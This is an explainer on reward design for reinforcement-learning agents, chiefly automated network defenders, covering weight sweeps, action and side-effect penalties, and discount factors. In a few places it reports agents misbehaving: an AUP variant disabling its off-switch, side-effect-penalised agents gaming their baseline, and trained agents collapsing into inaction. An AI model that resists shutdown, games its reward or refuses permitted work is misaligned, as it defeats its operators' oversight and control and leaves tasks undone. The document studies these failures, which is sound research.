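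The access score may somewhat overstate the agents' performance. The defender can open more ports by starting extra services. In CAGE 2 these are decoys, so some of the extra access may be to services that no real user needs.

The smooth middle region may partly reflect imperfect training. If the list is in order of weighting, the agent trained at 0.4 did worse on both objectives than the one trained at 0.3. With equal weights, the agent trained for that setting totals 1,394 points, but the one trained at 0.6 would total 1,829. Training on discounted returns could explain some of the mismatch, and random variation between training runs could explain the rest. The paper reports one policy per weighting, so running 1,000 episodes averages out chance in the game but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

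Anyone who runs a sweep can make the same check by scoring every trained agent under every weighting. If an agent trained for a different weighting scores much higher than the one trained for that weighting, the sweep hasn't found the best policy for it. Behaviour also doesn't always change smoothly with the weights. The sweep in SafeLife, a game for studying side effects, shows an abrupt switch, described in the section on the discount factor.

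O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried the Chebyshev rule. A few policies scored slightly higher than with the weighted sum, but more policies clustered at the extremes.

### Training one policy for each weighting

A sweep over the weights gives operators a set of trained agents. The team can test each one before anyone relies on it, and operators can choose by comparing outcomes instead of weights. They can also switch agents during an incident. When O'Driscoll and colleagues swapped the two extreme policies halfway through an episode, the results on both objectives changed visibly.

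The main drawback is training time. Each policy took about four hours, so 11 took almost two days. At that rate, the 64 weightings that Shah and Jeewa used for three objectives would take nearly 11 days, and many would produce duplicate policies.

Choosing weights at the switching points wastes fewer runs. Defenders A and B tie at an intrusion weight of 3.57, where each loses 57.9 points, so a team that has both should train the next agent there. If the new agent loses fewer points, it is a useful compromise. If no policy can beat that total, no weight between those that produced A and B will yield a better policy than those two. Optimistic linear support, one of the methods that Shah and Jeewa propose to study next, chooses its weights this way, but it still can't find policies that lie in a dent in the Pareto front.

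### Training one network for many trade-offs

A single network can also learn many trade-offs if it receives the desired trade-off as an input. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried a Pareto-conditioned network, which learns from past episodes what actions preceded different returns. An operator specifies a target return for each objective and the number of steps in which to reach these targets.

They trained the network for 10 million steps, which took about 48 hours, then gave it 11 targets taken from the results of their separate agents. Its behaviour barely changed from one target to another, and its returns varied widely between episodes. The researchers point out that this method can't tell a high return earned by good actions from one due to luck. Luck played a large part in their game because both the attacker and the users behaved randomly. If Meander happened to wander away from the important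 servers during an episode, the network could learn that whatever the defender did was effective.

Not all conditioned networks fail this way. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a simulated car that takes weights as input instead of target returns. The four weights cover speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness, and they drew new values at random for each training episode. After training, a higher weight on speed made the car drive faster, and a higher weight on comfort reduced jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), without any retraining.

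Surmann and colleagues put collisions and other basic driving errors in a separate reward that the user's weights did not change. A network defender could do the same, so that operators could adjust the priority of different services but not lower the penalty for losing the operational server.

Conditioning on weights doesn't remove the convexity limit, because the objectives still combine as a weighted sum. Malerba and Mannion allow other kinds of preference, such as a reward that counts only above a threshold, but warn that operators should give such an agent only preferences from the set used in training. A conditioned network also needs testing across its whole range of inputs, whereas a set of 11 agents needs 11 tests.

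### Adjusting an agent after training

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, left the trained agent unchanged and altered its choice of action during use. They used a version of CAGE 2 that has authentication, database and front-end servers. The reward did not cover these servers, so the PPO agent left them largely undefended. They then tried to make the agent protect the servers according to whether an operator prioritised confidentiality, integrity or availability.

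They wrote a second policy that scores each action by its immediate contribution to the chosen priority. The closer an action's score is to the best attainable, the more probable the action. The combined policy is:

π(a) = (1 − α) × π_RL(a) + α × π_align(a)

Here π_RL(a) is the probability that the trained policy takes action a, π_align(a) is the probability that the second policy takes it, and α is a number from 0 to 1. If the trained policy would restore the database server with probability 0.02 and the second policy would do so with probability 0.8, the combined probability is 0.41 when α is 0.5. The combined probability changes smoothly with α, but its consequences may change abruptly.

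With confidentiality as the priority on a network of 16 hosts, the unadjusted agent scored −588 on the ordinary reward. Its resilience drop, a measure of damage to the priority servers, was 0.61. At α = 0.5, the resilience drop fell to 0.29, but the score also fell, to −991. At α = 1, the resilience drop was only slightly lower, at 0.27, and the score fell to −3,648, which was worse than the −3,199 scored by a defender that only monitored the network. Restore penalties could account for at most 200 points over the 200 steps, so the attacker must also have done more harm to the rest of the network.

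An adaptive version sets α to 1 whenever the agent observes a successful attack on a priority server, and to 0 otherwise. In the same test it scored −970 with damage of 0.28, about the same as a fixed α of 0.5. Its advantage is clearer when the attacker ignores the priority servers. In that case, with availability as the priority, it scored −724, close to the unadjusted agent's −729, while a fixed α of 1 scored −2,974.

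The researchers compared these methods with training-time reward shaping, which adds a reward bonus for actions that serve the priority. They trained five agents per setting on networks of 16 to 61 hosts. The table gives the results for availability against an attacker that targeted the priority servers, with the ordinary score first and the damage second. Episodes were longer on larger networks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

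| Hosts | Monitors only | Unadjusted PPO | Largest training bonus | Fixed α = 0.5 | Adaptive α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3,199; 0.61 | −588; 0.61 | −1,146; 0.01 | −1,947; 0.15 | −1,842; 0.08 |
| 31 | −5,483; 0.59 | −1,054; 0.60 | −2,513; 0.02 | −5,610; 0.14 | −5,353; 0.08 |
| 46 | −8,343; 0.56 | −2,102; 0.59 | −2,974; 0.48 | −11,627; 0.14 | −11,206; 0.08 |
| 61 | −9,248; 0.63 | −2,358; 0.61 | −2,938; 0.61 | −17,833; 0.14 | −17,074; 0.08 |

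The training bonus worked best on the two smaller networks, where it nearly eliminated the damage with a smaller trade-off than the adaptive method. On the 61-host network, it gave no protection. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare or diluted for the agent to learn from as the number of available actions grew from 178 to 673. If so, longer training or better exploration might fix the problem, and the result doesn't show that the bonus was too small to make protection worthwhile.

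Adjusting the agent after training still protected the priority servers at every network size, but it left the rest of the network much worse off. At 46 and 61 hosts, the adaptive agent's ordinary score was worse than that of a defender that took no defensive action. The loss was much smaller when confidentiality was the priority. In that case, the adaptive agent scored −4,332 at 61 hosts and cut the damage from 0.61 to 0.32.

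Mujtaba and colleagues also report an alignment score, the share of steps on which the agent chose an action that served the priority. On every network, the score stayed near 0.5 for α = 0.5 and at 1 for α = 1. These values follow almost directly from the mixing formula, so they are weak evidence of protection. The score can also make failure look worse than it was. With confidentiality as the priority at 61 hosts, agents trained with the largest bonus scored only 0.06, but their damage of 0.35 was close to the adaptive agent's.

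The method avoids retraining, but someone still has to decide how much each action contributes to each priority. The second policy is based only on an action's immediate contribution, so it can't plan ahead. The adaptive rule reacts only after an attack on a priority server has succeeded, which leaves the server exposed for at least a step. Mujtaba and colleagues propose raising α at earlier signs of compromise, which would shorten the delay, but false alarms could then make the agent neglect the rest of the network.

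## Charging the agent for unnecessary actions

Outcome weights reward or penalize what happens to a network. A designer can also penalize what the agent does, to discourage delay or needless disruption. A fixed penalty per step applies whatever the agent does. A penalty per intervention applies when the agent takes a particular action, such as the 1-point penalty for Restore in CAGE 2. A side-effect penalty applies when an action changes the world more than doing nothing would. Any of these can produce an agent that does nothing or one that rushes to finish, and a penalty per intervention doesn't always reduce the number of interventions.

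### A flat cost per step

A flat penalty on every step gives an agent a reason to finish sooner when finishing its task ends the episode. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, as in CAGE 2, the penalty lowers every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

If an episode can end in failure, a high step penalty can make failing early score better than continuing. Under the 2018 intersection reward, staying parked for 100 steps lost 1 point and crashing after 10 steps lost 10.1. If the penalty were 0.2 points per step instead of 0.01, staying parked would lose 20 points and crashing only 12, so a car that saw no safe way across would score better by crashing than by waiting. This happens once the penalty exceeds about 0.11 points per step. University of Waterloo's *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1* covers the same effect in a small grid world,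 with step rewards that range from "life is good" to "life is painful". A high step penalty can also make an agent give up if giving up ends the episode.

Even a constant that leaves the best policy unchanged can disrupt training. Bates and colleagues added constants to a simple reward, which greatly affected agents trained with a common version of PPO. In that version, the policy and the agent's estimate of future reward share a single limit on update size. A constant of −1 per step adds up to −12.5 when γ is 0.92, and the large errors in the estimate left little room for policy updates. After the researchers separated the policy from the estimate and tuned the settings, the constants made little difference in most tests.

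### A cost per intervention

A higher penalty for an action raises its break-even point, which rules out the interventions with the weakest evidence first. Once the penalty exceeds any loss the action could prevent, the best policy never takes that action.

Because the Restore penalty in CAGE 2 is the same for every machine, the break-even point is much higher for a user host than for an enterprise server. *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simulator in which the penalty increases with the importance of the machine. If the loss from a breach increases in the same proportion, the break-even point is the same for every machine. A penalty that increases with importance would suit a network where rebuilding an important machine interrupts more people.

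Some designers reward the agent for doing nothing. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical reward function as −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for making no intervention. In episodes of fixed length, adding 0.1 for each idle step has the same effect as subtracting 0.1 for every action. Compared with doing nothing, restoring a host scores −1.1, and even a harmless scan scores −0.1. Penalising idleness instead gives the agent a reason to act when there is nothing to fix. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model wrote rewards for "proactive" defenders that included a substantial penalty for doing nothing.

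If every action carries the same penalty, drastic actions are also discouraged no more than mild ones. Suppose an agent loses 1 point each time it analyses a server, removes an intruder or rebuilds the server. It loses 1 point by rebuilding immediately, but 2 by analysing the server and then removing the intruder. To reduce its penalties, the agent may rush to rebuild, which is the most disruptive response.

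### Collapse into inaction

An agent can become passive because inaction is the best policy under its reward function, or because it never learns that acting would bring more reward. Lowering the action penalty fixes the first problem, but the second may need better exploration or a few demonstrations.

*MountainCarContinuous v0*, the documentation for a standard test task, describes a car that earns 100 points for reaching the top of a hill and loses points for the force it uses. The reward for reaching the top outweighs the force penalty, but an agent that doesn't get there soon enough learns that it is better not to move. Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous*, a version with multiple objectives, keeps the force penalty separate from a time penalty of 1 point per step. The force penalty favours staying still and the time penalty favours hurrying, so separating them lets a designer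 see which one is responsible for the behaviour.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, deliberately caused a collapse by training a language model to prove theorems with a penalty for each failed proof step and no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the surest way to avoid failed steps is not to attempt any. Adding credit for progress rescued one run of three.

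An outcome reward doesn't always keep an agent from avoiding risky actions. In an airline customer-service task, Li and Shi tested general rules such as confirming before making a change. Following these rules had little to do with solving the customer's problem, and within a few rounds of training the agent stopped taking risky actions altogether.

Penalties worked better when they targeted specific harmful actions. On a set of command-line tasks, Li and Shi penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and kept the reward for success. Over five training runs, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. This is good evidence that a penalty can reduce harm without making the agent passive. The evidence about the penalty's effect on success is weak because the small model rarely solved the tasks either way, with success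 rates of about 10% and 12%.

Li and Shi recommend penalising actions that a program can check, keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive, and giving credit for the acceptable alternative. They also recommend making sure that the agent tries that alternative early in training. A network simulator makes such precise penalties possible because it records which machines are infected. A designer could penalise every Restore for the downtime it causes and add a further penalty only when the machine was clean.

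### Training with and without a charge for Restore

According to *Ask the Expert* (2026), which uses a language model to guide a defender's training, hidden penalties lead simple agents either to hesitate while an attacker spreads or to disrupt critical services blindly. Bates and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how penalties affect trained defenders. They compared dense rewards, which score many states and actions, with sparse rewards, which are zero except in one or two situations.

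| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Disaster only | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Clean network and disaster | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Penalty per machine | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
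| Penalties with action charges | −1 for each compromised machine, −0.5 for Restore, −0.25 for a decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward, including −1 for Restore |

The researchers set up Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator, as a chain of 2 to 50 machines, with an attacker that struck on 90% of steps and never failed. The defender could scan or restore, and in some tests could also place decoys. In MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with its bugs fixed, the attacker was B-line. For each combination of reward and setting, the researchers trained 25 agents separately, and each trained agent then played 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

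To compare agents trained on different rewards, the researchers devised a ground-truth score. It counts the compromised machines after each side's move and uses the higher count as the score for that step. If the attacker compromises a third machine and the defender restores it before the step ends, the step scores 3, although an ordinary reward would count only two. The final score is the average over all steps, and lower is better. The score treats a laptop and the operational server alike and ignores downtime, so it measures only part of what a network's owners care about.

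These are the MiniCAGE results for agents trained with PPO:

| Reward | Restores per episode | On user machines | On enterprise servers | On the operational server | Ground-truth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 66.33 | 62.93 | 3.01 | 0.38 | 1.29 |
| Clean network and disaster | 75.18 | 62.86 | 5.18 | 7.15 | 1.35 |
| Standard, with a charge for Restore | 85.58 | 16.31 | 57.36 | 11.91 | 1.41 |
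| Disaster only | 28.60 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 17.17 | 2.77 |

The agents that were penalized for using Restore used it most. They also used it in different places, with two thirds of their Restores on enterprise servers. Under the standard reward, restoring a user host takes ten steps to make up for the penalty, while restoring an enterprise server takes one. Bates and colleagues suggest that this biased the agents towards leaving user hosts compromised and defending the servers. But the attacker reaches the servers through the user hosts, so an agent that avoids the penalty for restoring a user host may have to restore a server repeatedly. A penalty makes the agent less willing to intervene in a given situation, but it can also make situations that call for intervention more common.

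The agents penalized only for disruptions restored machines least often and defended worst. They used Restore mostly on the operational server, after the attacker had reached it, and suffered 4.93 disruptions per episode. Their reward gave them no reason to stop an attack early unless they could connect an early compromise with a disruption many steps later. Bates and colleagues also point out that as an agent trained this way improves, disruptions become rarer and it has less to learn from.

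### How much the Restore counts prove

The 85.58 Restores are not the best response to the standard reward. They account for about 86 of the roughly 99 points that these agents lost per episode. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, retrained the winning agent from the CAGE 2 competition with the same penalties and against the same attacker, and that agent lost only 15.99 points per episode. Since each Restore loses a point and no reward is positive, it must have averaged fewer than 16 Restores per episode.

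The competition agent had a fixed rule for choosing decoys and trained for 75,000 episodes, while the MiniCAGE agents used untuned default settings. So the standard reward can produce restraint if training goes well, but a designer can't count on the charge alone to produce it.

Yawning Titan allows a cleaner test because two of its rewards differ only in their action penalties. With decoys available, the penalties reduced Restores per episode from 88 to 81 when the attacker moved first, from 60 to 41 when the defender moved first, and from 89 to 81 when the order was random. The use of decoys, which carry half the penalty of a Restore, increased in all three cases. The penalties therefore worked roughly as intended, though mostly by shifting the defender to an action with a smaller penalty.

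Charging the agent for unnecessary actions didn't clearly improve security. Without charges, an average of 6.29 machines were compromised. With charges, the paper's summary gives 6.21, but its breakdowns by network size and by order of play both average 7.63.

Bates and colleagues say that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly, even without a penalty. This holds in MiniCAGE, but in Yawning Titan it depends on who moves first. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the clean-network reward restored a machine on all 100 steps, including those when the attacker was idle. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, they used Restore less than once per episode. The reward did not penalize either action, so the agents used whichever kept the network clean.

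The 2023 study had tested simpler changes to the CAGE 2 reward, training the agent 15 times on each version. Against B-line, multiplying or dividing every penalty by ten, or raising only the larger ones, made no significant difference. Against Meander, the baseline agent lost 17.00 points, but dividing the penalties by ten increased the loss to 43.70, and raising only the larger ones increased it to 42.21. Dividing every penalty by ten can't change which policy is best, so the increase to 43.70 must come from training. Adding a reward of 0.1 or 1 to steps without a penalty had little effect against either attacker. In their later paper, Bates and colleagues call the 2023 results inconclusive.

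### Whether sparse rewards lowered the risk

The 2026 paper's abstract credits sparse rewards with lower-risk policies. In Yawning Titan, the evidence supports this. In the worst 5% of cases, agents trained on the combined clean-network and disaster reward averaged 2.16 compromised machines, against 6.52 for those with action charges. In MiniCAGE, the paper's own tables contradict it:

| Reward | Average compromised machines | Worst 5% of cases | Disruptions per episode |
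|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Clean network and disaster | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Standard, with a charge for Restore | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

The clean-network agents had slightly fewer compromised machines on average, but over 50% more in the worst cases and about nine times as many disruptions. The researchers repeated the experiment with DQN, another standard algorithm, and found a similar gap, with 2.97 compromised machines in the worst cases against 2.32. The clean-network agents were more restrained, in that they used Restore less often, but they did less to avoid losses.

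Scores on the standard CAGE 2 reward show the same pattern. The clean-network agents had a better median than the charged agents (−0.97 points per step against −1.09) but a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99). Bates and colleagues attribute the bad cases to disruptions of the operational server, but the disruption counts don't fully explain them. At 10 points each, 0.28 disruptions subtract less than 3 points per episode, while the means differ by 38 points.

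Bates and colleagues acknowledge the worse tail in an appendix and suggest two explanations. The first is that the sparse agents may not have explored enough, in which case better settings could help. The second is that the best way to protect the operational server above all else may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker busy near its target, a strategy they consider untenable in practice. Their objection has some support, since the attacker gained privileged access to enterprise servers 21.80 times per episode against the charged agents and 1.31 times against the clean-network agents. An owner who cares mainly about the enterprise servers might prefer the clean-network agents, but one who cannot tolerate a disrupted factory should not.

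How well sparse rewards work also depends on the task. The clean-network reward works partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns rewards from the beginning. Bates and colleagues warn that other safety-critical tasks may lack this feature, and they don't claim sparse rewards are always better.

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier version of the Yawning Titan experiments, found a case where the clean-network reward loses its advantage. When the defender moved first and had no decoys, the network was clean at the end of a step only if the attacker was idle, which had a 10% chance. With 50 machines, the clean-network reward led to an average of 12.68 compromised machines, compared with 8.30 for a penalty per machine.

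Hicks and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 25 specialists, recommend sparse rewards when episodes start in the goal state. This is not independent support for the experiments, because Hicks and Bates also helped write up the experiments and the recommendation cites their work.

### A cost for changing the world

Charging for named actions works only if the designer can list the disruptive ones. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead charges for changes in what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal, the agent estimates Q, the return it could still earn if it pursued that goal after a given action. The charge depends on how far the action moves these estimates from what they would be after doing nothing:

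penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(action) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

scale = Q₁(nothing) + Q₂(nothing) + …

AUP reward = ordinary reward − λ × penalty / scale

Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and 3 and 5 if it takes the action. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 6 + 4 = 10, so the agent's reward is reduced by 0.4λ. Dividing by the scale makes the reduction independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ sets how much side effects matter compared with the task.

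The auxiliary goals don't have to include anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Breaking something or blocking a route tends to affect many goals at once, so a random set usually includes some of them.

The penalty needs a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) had shown that a poor choice of baseline can make an agent prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by others. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for ordinary events such as the hands of a clock moving, so it has a reason to stop them. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It can stop the penalties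 by putting the vase back to be broken, or by ending the episode quickly if it can. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing on that step, so it never penalizes doing nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In one, an agent that took the direct route to the goal pushed a crate into a corner and could not retrieve it. An ordinary agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of the worlds. A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead avoided it in all five. A version without planning failed in the world with an off-switch, because disabling the switch had only a delayed effect, which the one-step comparison penalized too little.

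In the sweep over λ, small values allowed the side effect to return in the crate world, and values above 1 stopped the agent from ever reaching the goal in every world that required it to. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary Q to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the total reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ is greater than 1, this is less than the 0 the agent scores by staying put. The limit depends on the goal's reward, so if the goal were worth 10 points, the limit would be 10.

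A low discount factor (γ) also made the penalty for ordinary movement large, because moving one step further from a reward reduces its value by half when γ is 0.5 but by only 0.4% when γ is 0.996. The best value in the crate world was about 0.996. Results got worse closer to 1 because the auxiliary values took longer to learn.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. An overly passive agent is easy to spot, while one that causes side effects may do harm before anyone notices. For a network defender, this tuning has to take place in simulation, because a passive defender on a real network would let attacks through. The section on constraints covers automatic methods for setting λ.

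Lowering λ may not lead to a good setting. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, almost everything the agent does incurs a large penalty. A λ low enough to let the agent act may then also let it cause harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a different side-effect penalty in a more complex game. The penalty almost always reduced performance, and no single value was clearly best. Some agents used all 1,000 steps without finishing a level because they had become either too conservative or too inept.

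The comparison with doing nothing can also penalise a defender for preventing damage. Suppose an attacker is about to destroy a database, and the auxiliary goals are worth 2 in total if the defender waits and 8 if it restores the server now. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 2, so the agent loses 3λ in reward for restoring the server. Penalising only decreases would remove this problem, but Turner and colleagues found that a decrease-only agent disabled its off-switch, since staying on didn't reduce its ability to achieve anything. A team that adapts AUP to network defence would have to decide which of these failures it can handle by other means.

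## Choosing the discount factor

Raising γ can make an agent intervene more or less, depending on which of its actions has the later negative consequences. In the two cases below, the agent changes its behaviour at the same value of γ, but it switches to holding back in one case and to intervening in the other.

### A gain now and a lasting failure later

Suppose an agent can take a safe action or a risky one at each step. The safe action earns 0 points and changes nothing. The risky action earns 1 point, but with probability p it causes a permanent failure, and the agent then loses L points on every later step. For example, running a database without backups saves a little every day until a disk fails.

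A permanent failure is worth −L/(1−γ) from the step on which its losses begin. If V is the value of always taking the risky action, then:

V = 1 + γ × [(1 − p) × V − p × L/(1 − γ)]

V = [1 − γpL/(1 − γ)] / [1 − γ(1 − p)]

The denominator is always positive, so V is below zero, and the safe action wins, when:

L > (1 − γ)/(γp)

With p at 1%, the loss per step that makes the safe action better falls steeply as γ rises:

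| Discount factor γ | Safe action wins if the failure loses more than |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1 points per step |
| 0.99 | 1.01 points per step |
| 0.999 | 0.10 points per step |

Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, set L to 10 and γ to 0.9 in this example. The risky action is then worth 0.917, while playing safe for one step and then returning to it is worth 0.826, so an agent that maximises its average return takes the risk. Above γ = 10/11, or about 0.909, the same agent plays safe. At 0.95, always taking the risk is worth about −15.

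With γ at 0.9, the agent fails after 100 steps on average, so over 1,000 steps it earns about 100 points and then loses about 9,000. Most of that loss comes far beyond its effective horizon of 10 steps. Thoppe and colleagues get the safe action at the same γ by using a risk-averse objective. In *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) study how risk aversion and the discount factor together affect the best policy.

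Reward weights and the discount factor are partly interchangeable. In this example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 has the same effect on the choice as multiplying L by 11. The equivalent multiplier depends on when the loss occurs, though. It is only 1.1 for a single loss on the next step, but 117 for a single loss 50 steps away. Raising γ therefore increases the weight of every delayed outcome, with larger increases for later outcomes.

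The simulator also has to keep penalizing the agent after a failure. Many simulators end the episode when the agent fails, so it loses nothing on later steps. In the example, this would make the risky action best at every γ. A one-off penalty of 100 at the end of the episode matches the permanent failure when γ is 0.9, but if the designer then raises γ to 0.99, the penalty has to rise to 1,000. If it stays at 100, the risky action is still the better choice however close γ is to 1.

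### A cost now and a saving later

Restoring a compromised machine in CAGE 2 has the opposite timing. The defender loses 1 point at once and saves c points on every later step, where c is 0.1 for a user host and 1 for a server. Assume that the intruder would otherwise stay for good, that it doesn't come back after the Restore, and that the saving begins on the next step. Restoring then pays when:

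γc/(1 − γ) > 1, or γ > 1/(1 + c)

γ has to exceed 10/11 (about 0.909) for a user host and 1/2 for a server. An agent with γ at 0.9 should therefore leave a user host compromised, even when certain of the infection, unless it expects the intruder to spread. If the saving began on the current step, the user-host threshold would be 0.9.

The threshold is 10/11 in both cases because each agent weighs 1 point now against an average of 0.1 points on every later step. The risky action gains the immediate point and loses the later ones, while Restore does the reverse. Above 10/11, the later points are worth more in total, so the agent with the risky action stops taking it and the agent with Restore starts rebuilding machines.

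When the defender is unsure whether the machine is compromised, γ sets the break-even probability, which is (1 − γ)/(γc):

| Discount factor γ | Break-even probability, user host | Break-even probability, server |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Restoring never pays | 11% |
| 0.95 | 53% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 to help a defender plan ahead would also make it about five times as ready to rebuild a machine on weak evidence. If false alarms are common, users would notice the unnecessary rebuilds.

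These figures change if the intruder can retake a restored machine. If it does so with probability q on each step, the threshold becomes γ > 1/(1 + c − q), which is 0.952 for a user host when q is 5%. When q is 10%, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, because the machine stays clean for only ten steps on average, so the saving never exceeds the penalty. The defender would need another reason to restore it, such as keeping the intruder away from the servers.

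Other interventions do their harm later. In Hammar and Stadler's model with three responses, blocking everyone by mistake lost about a hundred points of future service. With γ at 0.9, the same mistake would lose only about 9 points, so a short-sighted defender would be more willing to shut the service down. A designer therefore needs to know when each action's gains and losses arrive. Raising γ favours actions whose losses come before their gains and discourages the reverse. If an action has effects at several times, raising γ can first favour it and then count against it, as in the two-branch example of Samiei and colleagues.

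### Converting steps into time

Because γ applies per step, a designer who thinks in minutes or hours has to convert those times into steps. With γ at 0.99, the value of a reward halves with every 69 steps of delay, whether a step lasts a minute or a second.

It is often easier to start from the time over which an outcome should lose half its importance. If a step lasts d minutes and this half-life is h minutes, then:

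γ = 0.5^(d/h)

For a half-life of eight hours, γ should be 0.9986 with one-minute steps and 0.99976 with ten-second steps. Raising the old γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one keeps the agent's preferences the same when the step length changes. A γ of 0.99 per minute becomes 0.904 per ten minutes, or 0.99983 per second.

When the time between actions changes, penalties that build up over time need converting along with γ, because converting only one of them changes the agent's behaviour. For example, a defender that acts once a minute, loses 0.1 points a minute for a compromised user host and has γ at 0.99 has a break-even probability of 10% for a Restore. If the team speeds it up to one action every ten seconds and divides the per-step penalty by six but leaves γ alone, the break-even probability rises to 61%, because the agent now looks ahead about 17 minutes instead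 of 100. Raising γ to 0.9983 brings it back to 10%.

Some actions take longer than one step. In CAGE 4, every action has a duration, as *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* describes, and the simulator drops any new order to an agent that is still busy. The simulator deducts the point for a Restore when the order arrives, but the benefit comes only after the rebuild. If a rebuild took five steps under the CAGE 2 reward, the minimum γ needed to justify a Restore would rise from 0.5 to about 0.755 for a server and from 0.909 to 0.930 for a user host.

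CAGE 4 also penalizes Restore actions that it drops, so a defender that repeats the action instead of waiting for the rebuild to finish receives another penalty. A flag shows when an action is still in progress, but the challenge's documented observation does not include that flag.

When actions differ in length, the training code should discount by the number of steps that have passed. If it applies γ once per decision, it discounts a five-step rebuild and a one-step eviction equally, and the agent learns too weak a preference for the quicker action.

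### Episode ends and the chance of stopping

Whatever the value of γ, rewards and penalties that would come after the end of an episode don't count. Without discounting, a Restore on an infected user host needs ten steps to make up for its penalty. Discounting raises this to 11 steps at γ = 0.99, 15 at 0.95 and 25 at 0.92. An agent that can tell how much of the episode is left may learn to stop repairing machines towards the end, which would be a fault on a network that keeps running.

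Short episodes also limit the effect of a high γ. With 100 steps left, the break-even probability for a user host is 16% at γ = 0.99 and would still be 10% with no discounting. If the time limit exists only for convenience in training, the code can treat the last state as non-terminal and add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. The agent then learns to act as though the network keeps running.

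Discounting future rewards is mathematically the same as giving the episode a fixed chance of ending after each step. An agent with γ at 0.99 chooses as if it counted every reward in full but faced a 1% chance of the episode ending after each step. Some designers can therefore set γ from the actual chance that the agent's work will be cut short. If a company wipes and rebuilds every machine about once a day at unpredictable times, and the agent acts once a minute, the chance of a wipe is 1 in 1,440 per step, so γ should be about 0.9993.

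A designer can easily double-count the risk that an episode will end. If the simulator already has a 1% chance of ending the episode at each step, and the designer also sets γ to 0.99 to account for that risk, the combined discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The effective horizon is then about 50 steps instead of 100.

### Why values near 1 are harder to learn

Raising γ towards 1 gives later outcomes more weight, but it also makes the value of an action harder to learn. The agent learns that value from returns, and a longer horizon adds more random events to each one. If every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation of the return is 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 points at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22.4 at 0.999. Measuring the value of an action to the same precision therefore takes about 95 times as many episodes at 0.999 as at 0.9.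 The real figures are probably worse on a network, where the effects of bad luck tend to persist because an infected machine stays infected.

A very high γ may also have no added benefit. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite decision problem has a discount factor above which the best policy for the long-run average reward stays optimal. In the Restore example, every γ above 10/11 leads to the same decision about an infected user host. A designer who has calculated the values of γ at which important decisions change can set γ comfortably above the thresholds that should be crossed, without raising it further.

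### Training with a shorter horizon than the real one

An agent can also learn a better policy when trained with a lower γ than its owners would choose. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which expresses how much later outcomes matter, from the planning discount factor, an algorithm setting that can be lower.

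Their agent estimates from data how the environment responds to each action, then computes the best policy for that estimated model. Errors in the model compound over a long plan. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost compared with the truly best policy is at most:

(γ_eval − γ) × R / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ)/(2n)]

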